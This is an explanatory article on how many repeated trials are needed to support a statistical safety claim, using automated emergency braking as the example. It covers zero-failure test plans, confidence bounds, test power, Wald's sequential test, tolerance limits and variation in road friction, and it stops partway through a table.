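# How many repeated trials a safety claim needs when the test environment varies

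## What a claim based on repeated trials says

Engineers often estimate how often a physical system fails by running a car, robot or drone many times and scoring each run as a success or a failure. They use the tally to support a claim about how the system will perform in service. Working out how many runs are enough is simple when every run takes place under the same conditions. It is harder outdoors, where the road, light and weather vary from run to run. *Environment Imitation* (Shin, Shin and Bae, 2022) gives the example of a car that steers itself along the middle of a lane. Because the friction between tyres and ground is uneven, an engineer has to repeat the same drive and analyse the results statistically, which the paper says can take hundreds of repeats.

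Whether hundreds of trials is too many or far too few depends on what the engineer wants to claim. In a simpler case, a car travels at 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle and has to stop before hitting it, without anyone touching the pedals. This tests autonomous emergency braking, which Euro NCAP (2019), the European organisation that rates new cars for safety, defines as braking that the vehicle applies automatically when it detects a likely collision. If engineers run the test 20 times and the car stops every time, what have they shown about its braking?

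### The four parts of a claim

"It stopped 20 times out of 20" describes what happened. To turn it into a claim about the car, the engineers have to specify a goal, the conditions, a target and a confidence level.

A trial is one run from a defined start to a defined end, and its goal determines what counts as success. If the goal is to stop before an obstacle, testers must decide in advance how to score a run in which the bumper touches the obstacle at walking pace, or one in which a nervous test driver brakes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that a 90% success rate with retries is not equivalent to 90% at the first attempt. For automated vehicles, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, let "failure" mean a crash, a death, a near miss or a human taking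 over, depending on what the assessor cares about. The same set of runs could have a different failure rate under each definition.

Test conditions are the mix from which the engineers actually drew their trials, which here is perhaps one car on new tyres, on one dry track, on one afternoon. Operating conditions are the mix of surfaces, weather, traffic and tasks that the car will meet in service, and how often each occurs. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a system's designers built it for, from the operational profile, which adds the frequency of each condition. A manufacturer that lists "rain" without saying how often it rains has not yet given enough information to define a failure probability.

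Published test procedures are fairly clear about which conditions they cover. Euro NCAP defines its measure of tyre grip on the road surface as one made without water. ISO (2022), the international standards body, says its emergency-braking test applies to a "defined test scenario only". It adds that not enough is known about how a vehicle's dynamic properties, and these test results in particular, relate to avoiding accidents.

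The target is the largest failure probability that the claim allows. Test data cannot determine it, so someone has to choose it on other grounds. For example, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) takes the human probability of a fatal accident per kilometre and multiplies it by a factor between 1/1000 and 1/20, partly because automated driving is supposed to be safer and partly because faulty perception accounts for only a share of the total risk. The unit also matters, because a 1% chance of failure per emergency stop and a 1% chance per kilometre driven are very different requirements.

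The confidence level is how often the procedure behind the claim would give a bound that holds if the whole test campaign were repeated many times. Most people use 95%, by convention.

With all four parts in place, the result of the 20 runs reads like this:

> When this car approaches this obstacle at 50 km/h in conditions like those on the dry test track, the probability that it fails to stop before hitting it is at most 14%, with 95% confidence.

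Twenty successes in 20 trials support a much weaker safety claim than most people assume. Gao and colleagues show that the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence. After 50 trials without a failure, that limit falls to 5.8%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure, according to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

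### Observed rate, upper bound and significance

The observed failure rate in the example is 0 out of 20, or 0%, but this is a poor guide to the next thousand runs. A car that fails once in every 20 attempts on average would still get through 20 trials without a failure 36% of the time, so a clean record of this length is hardly surprising even from a bad car. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which argues against trying to validate automated cars statistically, proves a general version of this. If a system has an accident with probability *p*, then 1/*p* samples leave a fixed chance that nobody can tell it apart from a system that never has accidents. For small *p*, the chance of seeing no accident in that many samples is about 37%.

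The upper bound is the largest failure probability compatible with the results at the chosen confidence level. For 20 trials without a failure, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 13.9%, because a car with that failure probability would succeed 20 times in a row only 5% of the time. A car with a higher failure probability would do so less often.

Asking how many trials make a result "statistically significant" leads to the same calculation, framed as a hypothesis test. The engineers start from the hypothesis they hope to reject, that the failure probability is at or above the target. In many fields the hypothesis under test is that some effect is zero, but Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that it can also be that a quantity lies on one side of a chosen value, which they call a one-sided hypothesis. *Does Redundancy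 in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* uses this form for fatal accidents, so the car counts as too dangerous until the data make that hard to believe.

The engineers then work out how probable a record at least this good would be if the failure probability sat exactly at the target. Statisticians call the answer the P value. If it is at or below a cut-off fixed in advance, usually 5%, the engineers reject the hypothesis and call the result significant. The verdict on 20 clean trials depends entirely on the target:

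| Target | Chance of 20 clean trials at the target | Verdict at the 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.9% | Significant |
| 10% | 12% | Not significant |
| 1% | 82% | Not significant |

Whether 20 runs are significant depends on the stated target. A result that falls short of significance is no evidence that the car is unsafe, because the engineers may have run an excellent car too few times.

A test plan that protects the public well against bad cars can still reject most of the acceptable ones, so engineers should calculate its power before testing starts. Power is the chance that a system with a given true failure rate passes the plan. For example, a plan with a target failure rate of 1% might require 300 trials with no failures. A car that fails in 0.5% of trials has half the target failure rate but only a 22% chance of passing. A car that fails in 0.1% of trials has a 74% chance.

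### What 95% confidence does not mean

The claim about the car does not mean there is a 95% chance that the failure probability is below 14%, and reading it that way can be a large mistake.

Suppose a firm tests 1,000 designs, each with a true failure probability of 20%. About 12 will stop in all 20 runs by luck, and for each of these the engineers will announce a false upper bound of 13.9%. The procedure still meets its 95% confidence level, because the other 988 designs will fail at least once and get upper bounds above 20%, so the bound will be correct in almost 99% of the campaigns. The 95% refers to how often the bound is correct over many campaigns. The probability that this particular car meets the bound also depends on what sort of cars people bring to the test, which the 20 runs don't measure. Greenland and colleagues explain that to get this probability, the engineers would have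 to add a prior distribution, meaning an explicit assumption about which failure probabilities were plausible before the test.

Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s with this long-run meaning, and people, including experts, have misread them ever since. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% interval, all of which the study's designers considered false. About 2% got all six right, and experience made no meaningful difference. Critics have objected to parts of that questionnaire, but similar surveys in Spain and China also found high error rates. A safety engineer who presents a 95% bound to a manager or regulator should probably assume that the listener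 will think it means a 95% chance of safety.

### Independent trials from the same conditions

Greenland and colleagues also point out that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation holds. This point matters even more for outdoor testing. For repeated trials, there are two main assumptions.

The first assumption is that the trials are independent, which means that, for a car with a given failure probability, the outcome of one trial gives no information about the outcome of another. The second is that all trials come from the same conditions, so that each has the same failure probability before it begins. Individual runs can still differ. If the engineers tossed a coin before every run to choose a wet or a dry surface, the trials would satisfy both assumptions, and the upper bound would apply to that half-and-half mix. Repeating a trial is informative only if something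 varies, because a car, software and road that behaved identically each time would produce the same result in every run.

Both assumptions are doubtful outdoors. Twenty runs on one afternoon share a temperature, a set of tyres, a camera calibration and a strip of asphalt. If the asphalt gripped unusually well that day, all 20 runs benefited. Yang and colleagues discuss the same problem for robots, whose trials in one session can share lighting, calibration, temperature and an operator. In their hypothetical example, 300 trials are split into 15 sessions of 20, with a mild correlation within each session (0.1, on a scale where 1 means that all trials in a session turn out alike). The effective number of trials, meaning the number of independent trials that would give the same information, is then about 103. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 1% to nearly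 3%.

The second assumption stops holding as time passes. The track dries out, the sun drops into the camera's view, the brake pads wear, and a developer installs new software. Zhao and colleagues list software updates and changing environments among the reasons why a constant failure probability and independence may not hold for road vehicles, although they still consider the simple model a useful approximation. That seems fair for a short campaign on a closed track if the claim covers only that track, but it is harder to accept for months of driving through several seasons. The effect can be large. When AAA (2021), the American motoring organisation, tested driver-assistance systems in simulated rain, cars with lane-keeping assistance crossed the lane marker in 69% of the runs. The rain also affected automatic emergency braking.

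### Chance and ignorance

These doubts come from two kinds of uncertainty, which respond very differently to more testing. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) use their standard names, aleatoric and epistemic, in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey of 186 studies of machines that combine software with physical parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is natural variability, such as sensor noise or a gust of wind. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge. One of their examples is the friction coefficient, the ratio of the greatest braking force to the weight on the tyres, which engineers usually know only approximately. The same source of uncertainty can be of either kind. Day-to-day changes in the weather are aleatoric, but the uncertainty is epistemic if engineers have modelled the weather badly or hardly tested in it.

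For the braking car, the distinction becomes concrete with a device from *Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties* (2017). Its central quantity is the probability that a run meets the requirement, written as a function of the conditions at the start, θ. On dry asphalt the car has one probability of stopping in time, on wet asphalt another. Chance decides the outcome of a single run at a given θ. Which θ the car will meet in service, and how often, is a separate matter. The failure probability in service combines the two:

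failure probability = Σ (frequency of each condition × failure probability in that condition)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car fails once in 1,000 trials on dry roads and once in 20 on wet ones. If a tenth of its emergency stops happen in the wet, its failure probability is about 0.6%. If four tenths do, it is about 2.1%. The same car would therefore meet a 1% target in a dry region but miss it in a rainy one. More braking trials can't show how often buyers make emergency stops in the wet, so somebody has to estimate that from weather records or service data.

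More runs on the dry track make the dry estimate more precise but reveal little about other conditions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* warns that a vehicle tested on easy roads with little traffic can build up a long record without a human takeover and still be unsafe in congestion. To reduce ignorance, engineers have to do something other than repeat the test, such as measure the friction, wet the surface, or drive in another season. More runs do reduce both kinds of uncertainty if engineers draw each run at random from the operating conditions, because rain then occurs about as often in the tests as in service, but this is seldom possible on a track.

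Unmodelled variation is the hardest case to deal with. It comes from conditions that affect the outcome but that nobody controlled, recorded or sampled, such as a film of wet leaves or road polished smooth by traffic. The sum above leaves these conditions out because nobody knew to include them. After 3,000 clean runs on dry asphalt, the engineers could put the upper bound on the failure rate for dry asphalt at about 0.1%, but they would have learned nothing about wet leaves.

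## Calculating the number of trials under fixed conditions

Suppose the engineers limit their claim about the braking car to the dry test track, excluding wet leaves and polished asphalt for now. Every trial then has the same failure probability, and no trial affects another. The number of trials therefore depends only on the target, the confidence level and how many failures the engineers will accept.

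### Trials without a failure

A car with failure probability *p* succeeds in one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and in *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The engineers want this chance to be small for any car that is too dangerous. Let p₀ be the target and α the largest acceptable chance of passing a car that only just misses it, so that the confidence level is 1 − α. Worse cars are less likely to get through, so it is enough to check a car exactly at the target:

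(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − p₀), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p₀)

For a target of 1% at 95% confidence, the number of trials is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, which rounds up to 299. *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing Attribute and Variables Demonstration Test Planning* (Falk and Meeker, 2023) uses the same formula for the metal parts of artificial heart valves. The usual requirement for these parts is 90% reliability with 95% confidence, so 29 parts must survive the whole test.

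| Target | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Dividing the target failure rate by ten multiplies the number of trials needed by about ten. If each emergency stop takes five minutes to set up and run, a 1% claim requires about 25 hours of track time and a 0.01% claim about 2,500 hours. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% adds only about half as many trials again.

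Published counts sometimes differ by one because of rounding. In *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, a paper on computer models of nuclear plants, Pál and Makai (2002) round to the nearest whole number and get 58 and 298 instead of 59 and 299, although they note that engineers use 59. Larger differences are suspect. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The formula gives 22, and 14 trials without a failure give only 77% confidence on their own, so the smaller number must depend on some further assumption.

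### The rule of three

When the target p₀ is small, ln(1 − p₀) is very close to −p₀. Since ln(0.05) is very close to −3, the formula simplifies to *n* ≈ 3/p₀. Equivalently, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials always gives a failure-rate bound slightly higher than the exact one. For 20 clean trials it gives 15%, against an exact bound of 13.9%, and for 100 it gives 3%, against 2.95%. The 3 applies only at 95% confidence. At 90% it becomes 2.3, and at 99% it becomes 4.6. The same numbers apply when engineers count failures per mile instead of per trial.

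Drug researchers routinely use the rule because trials often end without a single case of the side effect in question. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule's origin is unknown, but medical writers were discussing it by 1975 and regulators now require it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a drug is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same caution applies to vehicle tests. If the crew would miss a light touch of the bumper in one run out of ten, 300 runs without a recorded failure may include failures the crew missed.

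### The exact bound after a failure

Suppose one of the 20 runs had ended in a collision. The observed failure rate is now 5%, but what is the upper bound? The reasoning is the same as before, except that the engineers now ask how likely a car with failure probability *p* would be to fail *k* times or fewer in *n* trials. They raise *p* until this chance falls to α:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

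Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* trials fail. The value of *p* that solves the equation is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. With no failures, the sum has only one term and the equation reduces to the formula above. With one failure in 20 trials, the bound is 21.6%, compared with 13.9% for no failures.

Statisticians call this bound exact because it comes straight from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures in independent trials with the same failure probability. Approximations based on the bell curve are common, but they can flatter a system that rarely fails. In an example with 100 runs, Pál and Makai calculate the bound both ways. With no failures, the exact bound is 2.96% and the approximation gives 2.63%. With one failure, the figures are 4.66% and 4.36%. There is another trap in statistical software, which often reports a two-sided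 interval with 2.5% of the risk at each end. For two failures in 100 runs, the upper end of that interval is 7.0%, while the one-sided bound is 6.2%. Either is correct if the engineers label it properly. (Simulation studies often use looser formulas, such as Hoeffding's inequality, that usually require many more runs for rare failures.)

The equation also gives the number of trials needed if the engineers plan to accept some failures. For a target of 1%, the number rises from 299 with no failures to 473 with one and 628 with two. Even if the plan accepts two failures, the observed failure rate can be no higher than about 0.3%, well below the target.

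### Extending a test after a failure

Suppose the engineers plan 299 trials and the car fails once. Since 473 trials with one failure also support a 1% claim, someone suggests running another 174. If the car doesn't fail again, can they make the 1% claim?

Engineers who plan 299 trials and run 174 more after a single failure can't claim with 95% confidence that a car's failure probability is below 1%, because the extension gives a bad car a second chance to pass. A car with a failure probability of exactly 1% has a 4.95% chance of getting through the first 299 trials without a failure. It has a further 2.6% chance of failing exactly once in those trials and then getting through the next 174. The total is 7.6%, so the real confidence level is 92.4%. If the engineers are also willing to go on to 628 trials after a second failure, the chance of passing rises to 9.3%. If they were willing to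 keep extending the test without limit, such a car would be certain to pass eventually.

The same data would have supported a valid claim if the engineers had chosen the 473-trial plan from the start. A confidence level depends on the whole procedure, including what the engineers would have done if the results had been different. Someone who would have stopped after 299 clean trials is following a different procedure from someone who would have carried on.

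Restarting the count after every failure is worse. Suppose a team finds a plausible cause for each failure, makes a change that has no real effect and starts again from zero. A car with a 1% failure probability will eventually produce 299 clean trials in a row, after about 1,900 trials on average. Excluding a failed run afterwards because of a gust of wind or a tired driver undermines the claim in the same way. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* points out that developers may already have tuned a system to pass its zero-failure test. This is harmless if the final trials are fresh, but the runs that guided the tuning can't also serve as proof.

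Engineers can keep the option of extending a test if they set the rule for it in advance and require more trials from the start. For example, they could agree to accept the car after 368 trials with no failures or, if it fails once in those 368, after 497 trials in total with no further failure. A car whose failure rate is exactly the 1% target passes this plan just under 5% of the time.

### The chance that a good car passes

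Test plans that allow no failures often reject good cars. A car with a true failure probability of 0.2%, one-fifth of a 1% target, has only a 55% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure (0.998²⁹⁹ = 0.55), so the plan would reject it about 45% of the time.

*Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) describes a test plan by two numbers, the number of trials and the largest number of failures that still counts as a pass. Each plan carries a consumer's risk, the chance that a bad system passes, and a producer's risk, the chance that a good one fails. Power is one minus the producer's risk. Plans that accept more failures can hold the consumer's risk at 5% while reducing the producer's risk, but they need more trials. For a 1% target the exchange looks like this:

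| Failures accepted | Trials | Power if true rate is 0.5% | Power if true rate is 0.2% | Power if true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 93% | 99% |

A manufacturer that believes its car fails in 0.2% of trials is probably better off choosing 628 trials over 299, because roughly doubling the track time cuts the risk of wrongly failing the test from 45% to 13%. Falk and Meeker find the same pattern with much smaller tests. A heart valve part with 99% reliability has a 75% chance of passing the 29-part test for 90% reliability and a 92% chance of passing a 46-part test that accepts one fracture.

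A car that is only slightly better than the target needs many more trials. With a true failure probability of 0.5%, reaching 80% power takes nearly 2,000 trials. Improving the car first may be cheaper than running that many.

Power depends on the true failure probability, which nobody knows. A manufacturer that overestimates its car's safety will plan too few trials and probably fail the test. This mistake costs the manufacturer money but doesn't raise the 5% risk to the public.

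### Wald's sequential test

All the plans above fix the number of trials before testing starts, which wastes trials when the answer becomes obvious early. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for factory inspection in which inspectors check the evidence after every item and stop as soon as it is strong enough. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes the method, now known as the sequential probability ratio test. It avoids the problem with improvised extensions because the engineers set the stopping rule, including what happens after each failure, before the first trial.

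For the braking car, the test works as follows.

1. Choose two failure probabilities to tell apart. Here these are p₀ = 1%, the target, and p₁ = 0.2%, the failure probability of a car that the engineers would want to accept.
2. Choose two error rates. Let α = 5% be the chance of accepting a car at 1%, and β = 10% the chance of rejecting a car at 0.2%. An abstract of Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) stresses that the investigator is free to decide which risks are affordable.
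3. Work out the two limits. The upper one is (1 − β)/α = 18 and the lower one is β/(1 − α) = 0.105.
4. Start with a ratio of 1 and update it after each trial. A success is slightly more likely with the good car, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.998/0.99, or 1.0081. A failure is five times more likely with the bad car, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.2.
5. Accept the car if the ratio reaches 18, reject it if the ratio falls to 0.105, and otherwise run another trial.

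Nobody has to calculate the ratio at the trackside. On a chart of failures against trials, the two limits become parallel straight lines. Vasanthamani, in *Statistical Quality Control*, writes the acceptance line as −h₁ + *sn* and the rejection line as h₂ + *sn*, where *n* is the number of trials so far. With the error rates above, the engineers accept the car when the number of failures is at or below −1.79 + 0.00498*n*, and reject it when the number is at or above 1.39 + 0.00498*n*. They can turn this into a table before testing:

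| Failures so far | Accept at trial | Reject if the latest failure came by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | – |
| 1 | 561 | Never |
| 2 | 762 | 122 |
| 3 | 963 | 323 |
| 4 | 1,164 | 524 |

Suppose the car stops in time in its first 139 trials, which raises the ratio to 3.1. In trial 140 the car hits the obstacle, and the ratio drops to 0.61. This is well above 0.105, so testing continues. The car doesn't fail again, and the ratio rises by 0.8% per trial until it passes 18 in trial 561, when the engineers accept the car. If a second failure had come in trial 300, they would have continued to trial 762, barring another failure. A third failure by trial 323 would have ended the test.

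With these settings, the sequential test takes about 530 trials on average for a car with a failure probability of 0.2%, and about 310 for a car at 1%. The fixed plan with comparable error rates takes 773 trials, or about 390 on average for the 1% car if the engineers stop at the fourth failure. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average at either of the two chosen failure probabilities.

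Some tests run much longer than the average. If a car's true failure probability lies between 0.2% and 1%, the ratio tends to stay between the limits, and in principle the test could go on indefinitely. In practice, inspectors usually set a maximum length, which changes the error rates a little and so belongs in the plan from the start. Even a car with no failures needs 360 trials to pass, 61 more than under the failure-free plan.

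Wald's limits are also approximate, because a single failure can push the ratio well past the lower limit. In this example, the true chance of accepting a car at 1% is about 5.2%, and the chance of rejecting one at 0.2% is about 6%. Raising the upper limit from 18 to 20 guarantees that the first figure is at most 5%, but lengthens the shortest possible test to 373 trials. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound, which would be 0.84% for one failure in 561 trials, doesn't apply to these results because it assumes that the engineers fixed the number of trials in advance.

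### Recording the margin instead of pass or fail

A car that stops three metres short of the obstacle and one that stops three centimetres short get the same pass/fail score, though most engineers would find the second much more worrying. Recording the distance left at standstill, called the margin here, preserves this difference.

They can then calculate a tolerance limit, a margin that at least a stated share of all stops (the coverage) will exceed, with a stated confidence. ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data determination of statistical tolerance intervals* gives two methods, one for measurements that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and one for any continuous distribution.

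The distribution-free method uses the smallest margin in the tests as the limit. If exactly 95% of all stops leave a margin greater than some distance *d*, the smallest of *n* margins exceeds *d* only when all *n* do. This happens with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is just under 5% for 59 runs. So if the smallest margin in 59 runs is 0.8 metres, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of stops under the same conditions leave 0.8 metres or more. The statistician Samuel Wilks found this method, and its formula is equivalent to the one for the failure-free count. Engineers who don't want to rely on one extreme run can use the second-smallest margin, but this requires 93 runs.

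Pál and Makai tested the method on a skewed distribution whose true 95th percentile was 27.7. They generated 1,000 samples of 58 values and used the largest value in each sample as the upper limit. This limit exceeded 27.7 in 949 samples, close to the intended 95%, but the limits ranged from 22.6 to 132.3. A distribution-free limit is therefore reliable over many campaigns but may be far too cautious in any one of them. In *Mean-Tilted Intervals* (2026), two-sided intervals of Wilks's type also reached their intended confidence level across eight differently shaped distributions. With samples of 50 and a coverage of 90%, they succeeded in 95.6% to 97.7% of the simulations.

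The method gives its result in metres, so a manager can see whether the car passed comfortably or barely, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for a given coverage. The limit is useful only if the engineers know what to compare it with. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) shows a weakness that arises when the safety criterion itself contains a random quantity, as it would here if the obstacle's position varied from run to run and nobody measured it.

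A test with several measurements may need more runs. If the car must both stop in time and stay in its lane, 59 runs are still enough when the engineers count a run as a success only if it meets both goals. If they instead want a limit for each margin and 95% joint coverage, they need 93 runs, because the worst stop and the worst drift may come from different runs.

### Normal tolerance limits and their tails

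The real saving comes from assuming a shape for the distribution. If margins follow a normal distribution, every run says something about the tail, because the mean and standard deviation determine the whole curve. The lower tolerance limit is then

limit = mean − k × standard deviation

where *k* depends on the coverage, the confidence level and the number of runs. For 99% coverage at 95% confidence, *k* is about 3.3 with 20 runs. It would be 2.33 if the engineers knew the mean and standard deviation exactly, and the difference allows for estimating them from a small sample.

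Suppose the car leaves 3.0 metres on average in 20 stops, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The limit is 1.35 metres, so the engineers can claim that at least 99% of stops leave more than that. With pass/fail scores, it would take 299 runs to claim a failure rate below 1%. The engineers could also use the same model to bound the probability that the car hits the obstacle. That upper bound is below 1 in 100,000, compared with 13.9% from pass/fail scores on the same 20 runs.

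The extra precision comes entirely from assuming that the margins follow a bell curve, and 20 runs can't test that assumption so far into the tail. Suppose that in one stop out of 50 the camera recognises the obstacle late and the car hits it, while the margins in the other 49 follow the bell curve. There is a 67% chance that no late detection occurs in 20 runs. The engineers then see margins clustered around three metres and announce a collision probability below 1 in 100,000, when the true figure is 2%. Their weaker claim, that 99% of stops leave at least 1.35 metres, is also false. A method with a nominal confidence level of 95% is therefore wrong in about two campaigns out of three. Plotting the 20 margins to check for normality wouldn't reveal the problem, because the data in these cases include no late detections.

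This matters in practice because complex machines often have rare, separate causes of failure. Pál and Makai warn that unwarranted assumptions about the exact shape of a distribution can be particularly dangerous. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) found that, in simulations with lopsided mixtures of distributions, the standard Student-t interval missed the true mean more often than it should. Claims about the far tail depend much more on the distribution's shape than claims about the mean do.

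*A Comparison of Methods for Representing Sparsely Sampled Random Quantities* (Romero, Swiler and colleagues, 2013) tested five ways of describing a random quantity from 2, 8 or 32 samples, in thousands of simulated trials. Tolerance intervals based on the normal distribution were among the two best methods, even though some of the true distributions were uniform or triangular. But none of the basic shapes had a heavy tail or a rare second mode, and the aim was to cover the central 95% of values. The study therefore supports using normal limits for moderate coverage when a single well-understood process produces the variation, but gives little support for extrapolating from 20 stops to a probability of one in 100,000.

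Engineers can get some evidence about the tail by making the test harder until the system fails. Falk and Meeker recommend this for heart valves even when the main test is pass/fail, using strains high enough to break some parts and show where and how they fracture. For the car, this would mean starting closer to the obstacle or driving faster. If the car collides because the margin shrinks gradually to zero, the bell curve has some physical support. If it collides because the camera loses the obstacle, the engineers have found a separate cause of failure and need to count how often it occurs.

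## When road friction varies between trials

The calculations so far assume that every trial has the same failure probability. This is rarely true of a car braking outdoors, because its stopping distance depends heavily on the friction coefficient μ, which varies between trials. A modest drop in friction can raise the probability that the car fails to stop in time from 0 to 1.

### The friction at which the car starts to fail

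A car moving at speed *v* covers a distance *v·t* during the delay *t* before its brakes bite, and then v²/(2μg) while it brakes, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²):

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2μg)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car travels 4.2 metres before it starts braking and 9.8/μ metres while braking. If it recognises the obstacle from 20 metres away and μ is 0.9, it needs 15.1 metres and stops almost 5 metres short of the obstacle. If μ is 0.5, it needs 23.8 metres and hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h. The car fails every time μ is below a critical friction of about 0.62.

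A delay of 0.3 seconds is realistic. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025) allows 0.2 seconds for detection and 0.12 seconds for the brakes to respond. Road engineers also use the braking part of the formula. The Danish version, in Trafitec's *Braking distance, friction and behaviour* (2024), adds the road's gradient to μ, so on a 5% descent the car would need a μ of 0.67 instead of 0.62.

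The formula underestimates stopping distance because it assumes full braking force throughout. In *OSC2Runner* (2026), a simulated car braking from 80 km/h at a friction coefficient of 0.4 took 125 metres to stop, while the simple calculation gave 70.5 metres. A real car would probably start to fail at a coefficient somewhat above 0.62.

The critical friction also depends on when the system starts to brake. To avoid false alarms, many systems brake only at the last moment that should still let the vehicle stop in time. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated such a system in 925 reconstructed crashes at German intersections. Its braking was timed for a deceleration of 9 m/s² with half a metre in reserve, which at 50 km/h requires a μ of nearly 0.9. Friction at the crash sites averaged 0.81 and went as low as 0.18. Unexpectedly low friction was the most common reason the system failed to prevent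 a crash, accounting for 27.7% of all cases.

### How much friction varies

The most useful measurements come from cars braking as hard as they can. *Comparison of standardised roughness measurement methods and friction potential tests*, by Müller and Müller, reports 2,080 full stops with anti-lock brakes (ABS) at 32 points around Berlin, in all weathers over about a year. On dry asphalt, μ ranged from 0.66 to 1.05, partly because the route crossed several kinds of asphalt. On dry cobblestones it fell as low as 0.53, so the braking car could fail there even in dry weather.

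*Experimental Study on Road Friction Variation and Stopping Distance Uncertainty* (Karyotakis, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports friction measurements on snow in northern Sweden. *muSync-GS* (2026), which describes a system that generates driving video, gives figures for fresh snow. *Tire/Ice Friction Values* (1996) gives the conventional figure for ice and reports that friction varied from it by large percentages in three years of tests on winter roads and an ice rink.

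| Surface | Friction coefficient | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.66–1.05 | 14–19 m | Müller and Müller |
| Dry cobblestones | 0.53–0.85 | 16–23 m | Müller and Müller |
| Packed snow | 0.33–0.44 | 27–34 m | Karyotakis and colleagues |
| New snow | 0.20–0.25 | 43–53 m | *muSync-GS* |
| Ice | About 0.10 | About 100 m | *Tire/Ice Friction Values* |

It is harder to tell whether a wet road's friction is above the critical value. According to a calculation in *On the nature of surface roughness with application to contact mechanics*, asphalt loses about 30% of its friction when wet, which would take a road from 0.85 to just below the critical value. Yet Karyotakis and colleagues measured a μ of about 1.0 on wet asphalt at a Swedish proving ground, higher than on many dry roads in Berlin. Logging a road only as "wet" is therefore little help in determining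 whether the car could have stopped.

Friction also varies within a single surface. Karyotakis and colleagues tried to remove every known source of variation by repeating hard stops with the same car and tyres on a uniform track within a short time. The highest and lowest values of μ still differed by up to 0.09. Average μ also differed between two areas of one packed-snow track, at 0.40 and 0.33 for one type of tyre. A difference of 0.1 matters much more on slippery roads. A drop in μ from 1.05 to 0.95 adds one metre to the stopping distance from 50 km/h, while a drop from 0.4 to 0.3 adds eight.

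Friction also depends on the tyres. According to *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023), a badly worn tyre gets about 80% of the friction of a new one. On a road where new tyres achieve 0.75, the braking car needs 17.3 metres and passes, but with worn tyres it needs 20.6 metres and fails. ISO cautions in its standard for measuring road friction that readings change with surface age, use and contamination, so a track's friction value can go out of date.

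### Averaging over the friction met in service

Let p(μ) be the failure probability on a surface whose average friction is μ. If grip were uniform, p(μ) would be 1 below the critical value and 0 above it. Small differences between stops make the change gradual. If individual stops scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 0.025, roughly in line with the Swedish results, the car fails in about 0.1% of stops on a surface averaging 0.70, 12% at 0.65 and 80% at 0.60.

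The overall failure probability is the average of p(μ) over the friction that the car meets in service:

failure probability = ∫ p(μ) f(μ) dμ

Here f(μ) is the distribution of friction across emergency stops. This is the continuous version of the earlier sum over wet and dry roads. Zhao and colleagues write the same average over every operating condition, of which friction is only one. An example with four surfaces and invented frequencies shows how it works:

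| Average friction | Share of emergency stops | Failure probability | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.70 | 22% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.60 | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| 0.35 | 3% | 100% | 3% |

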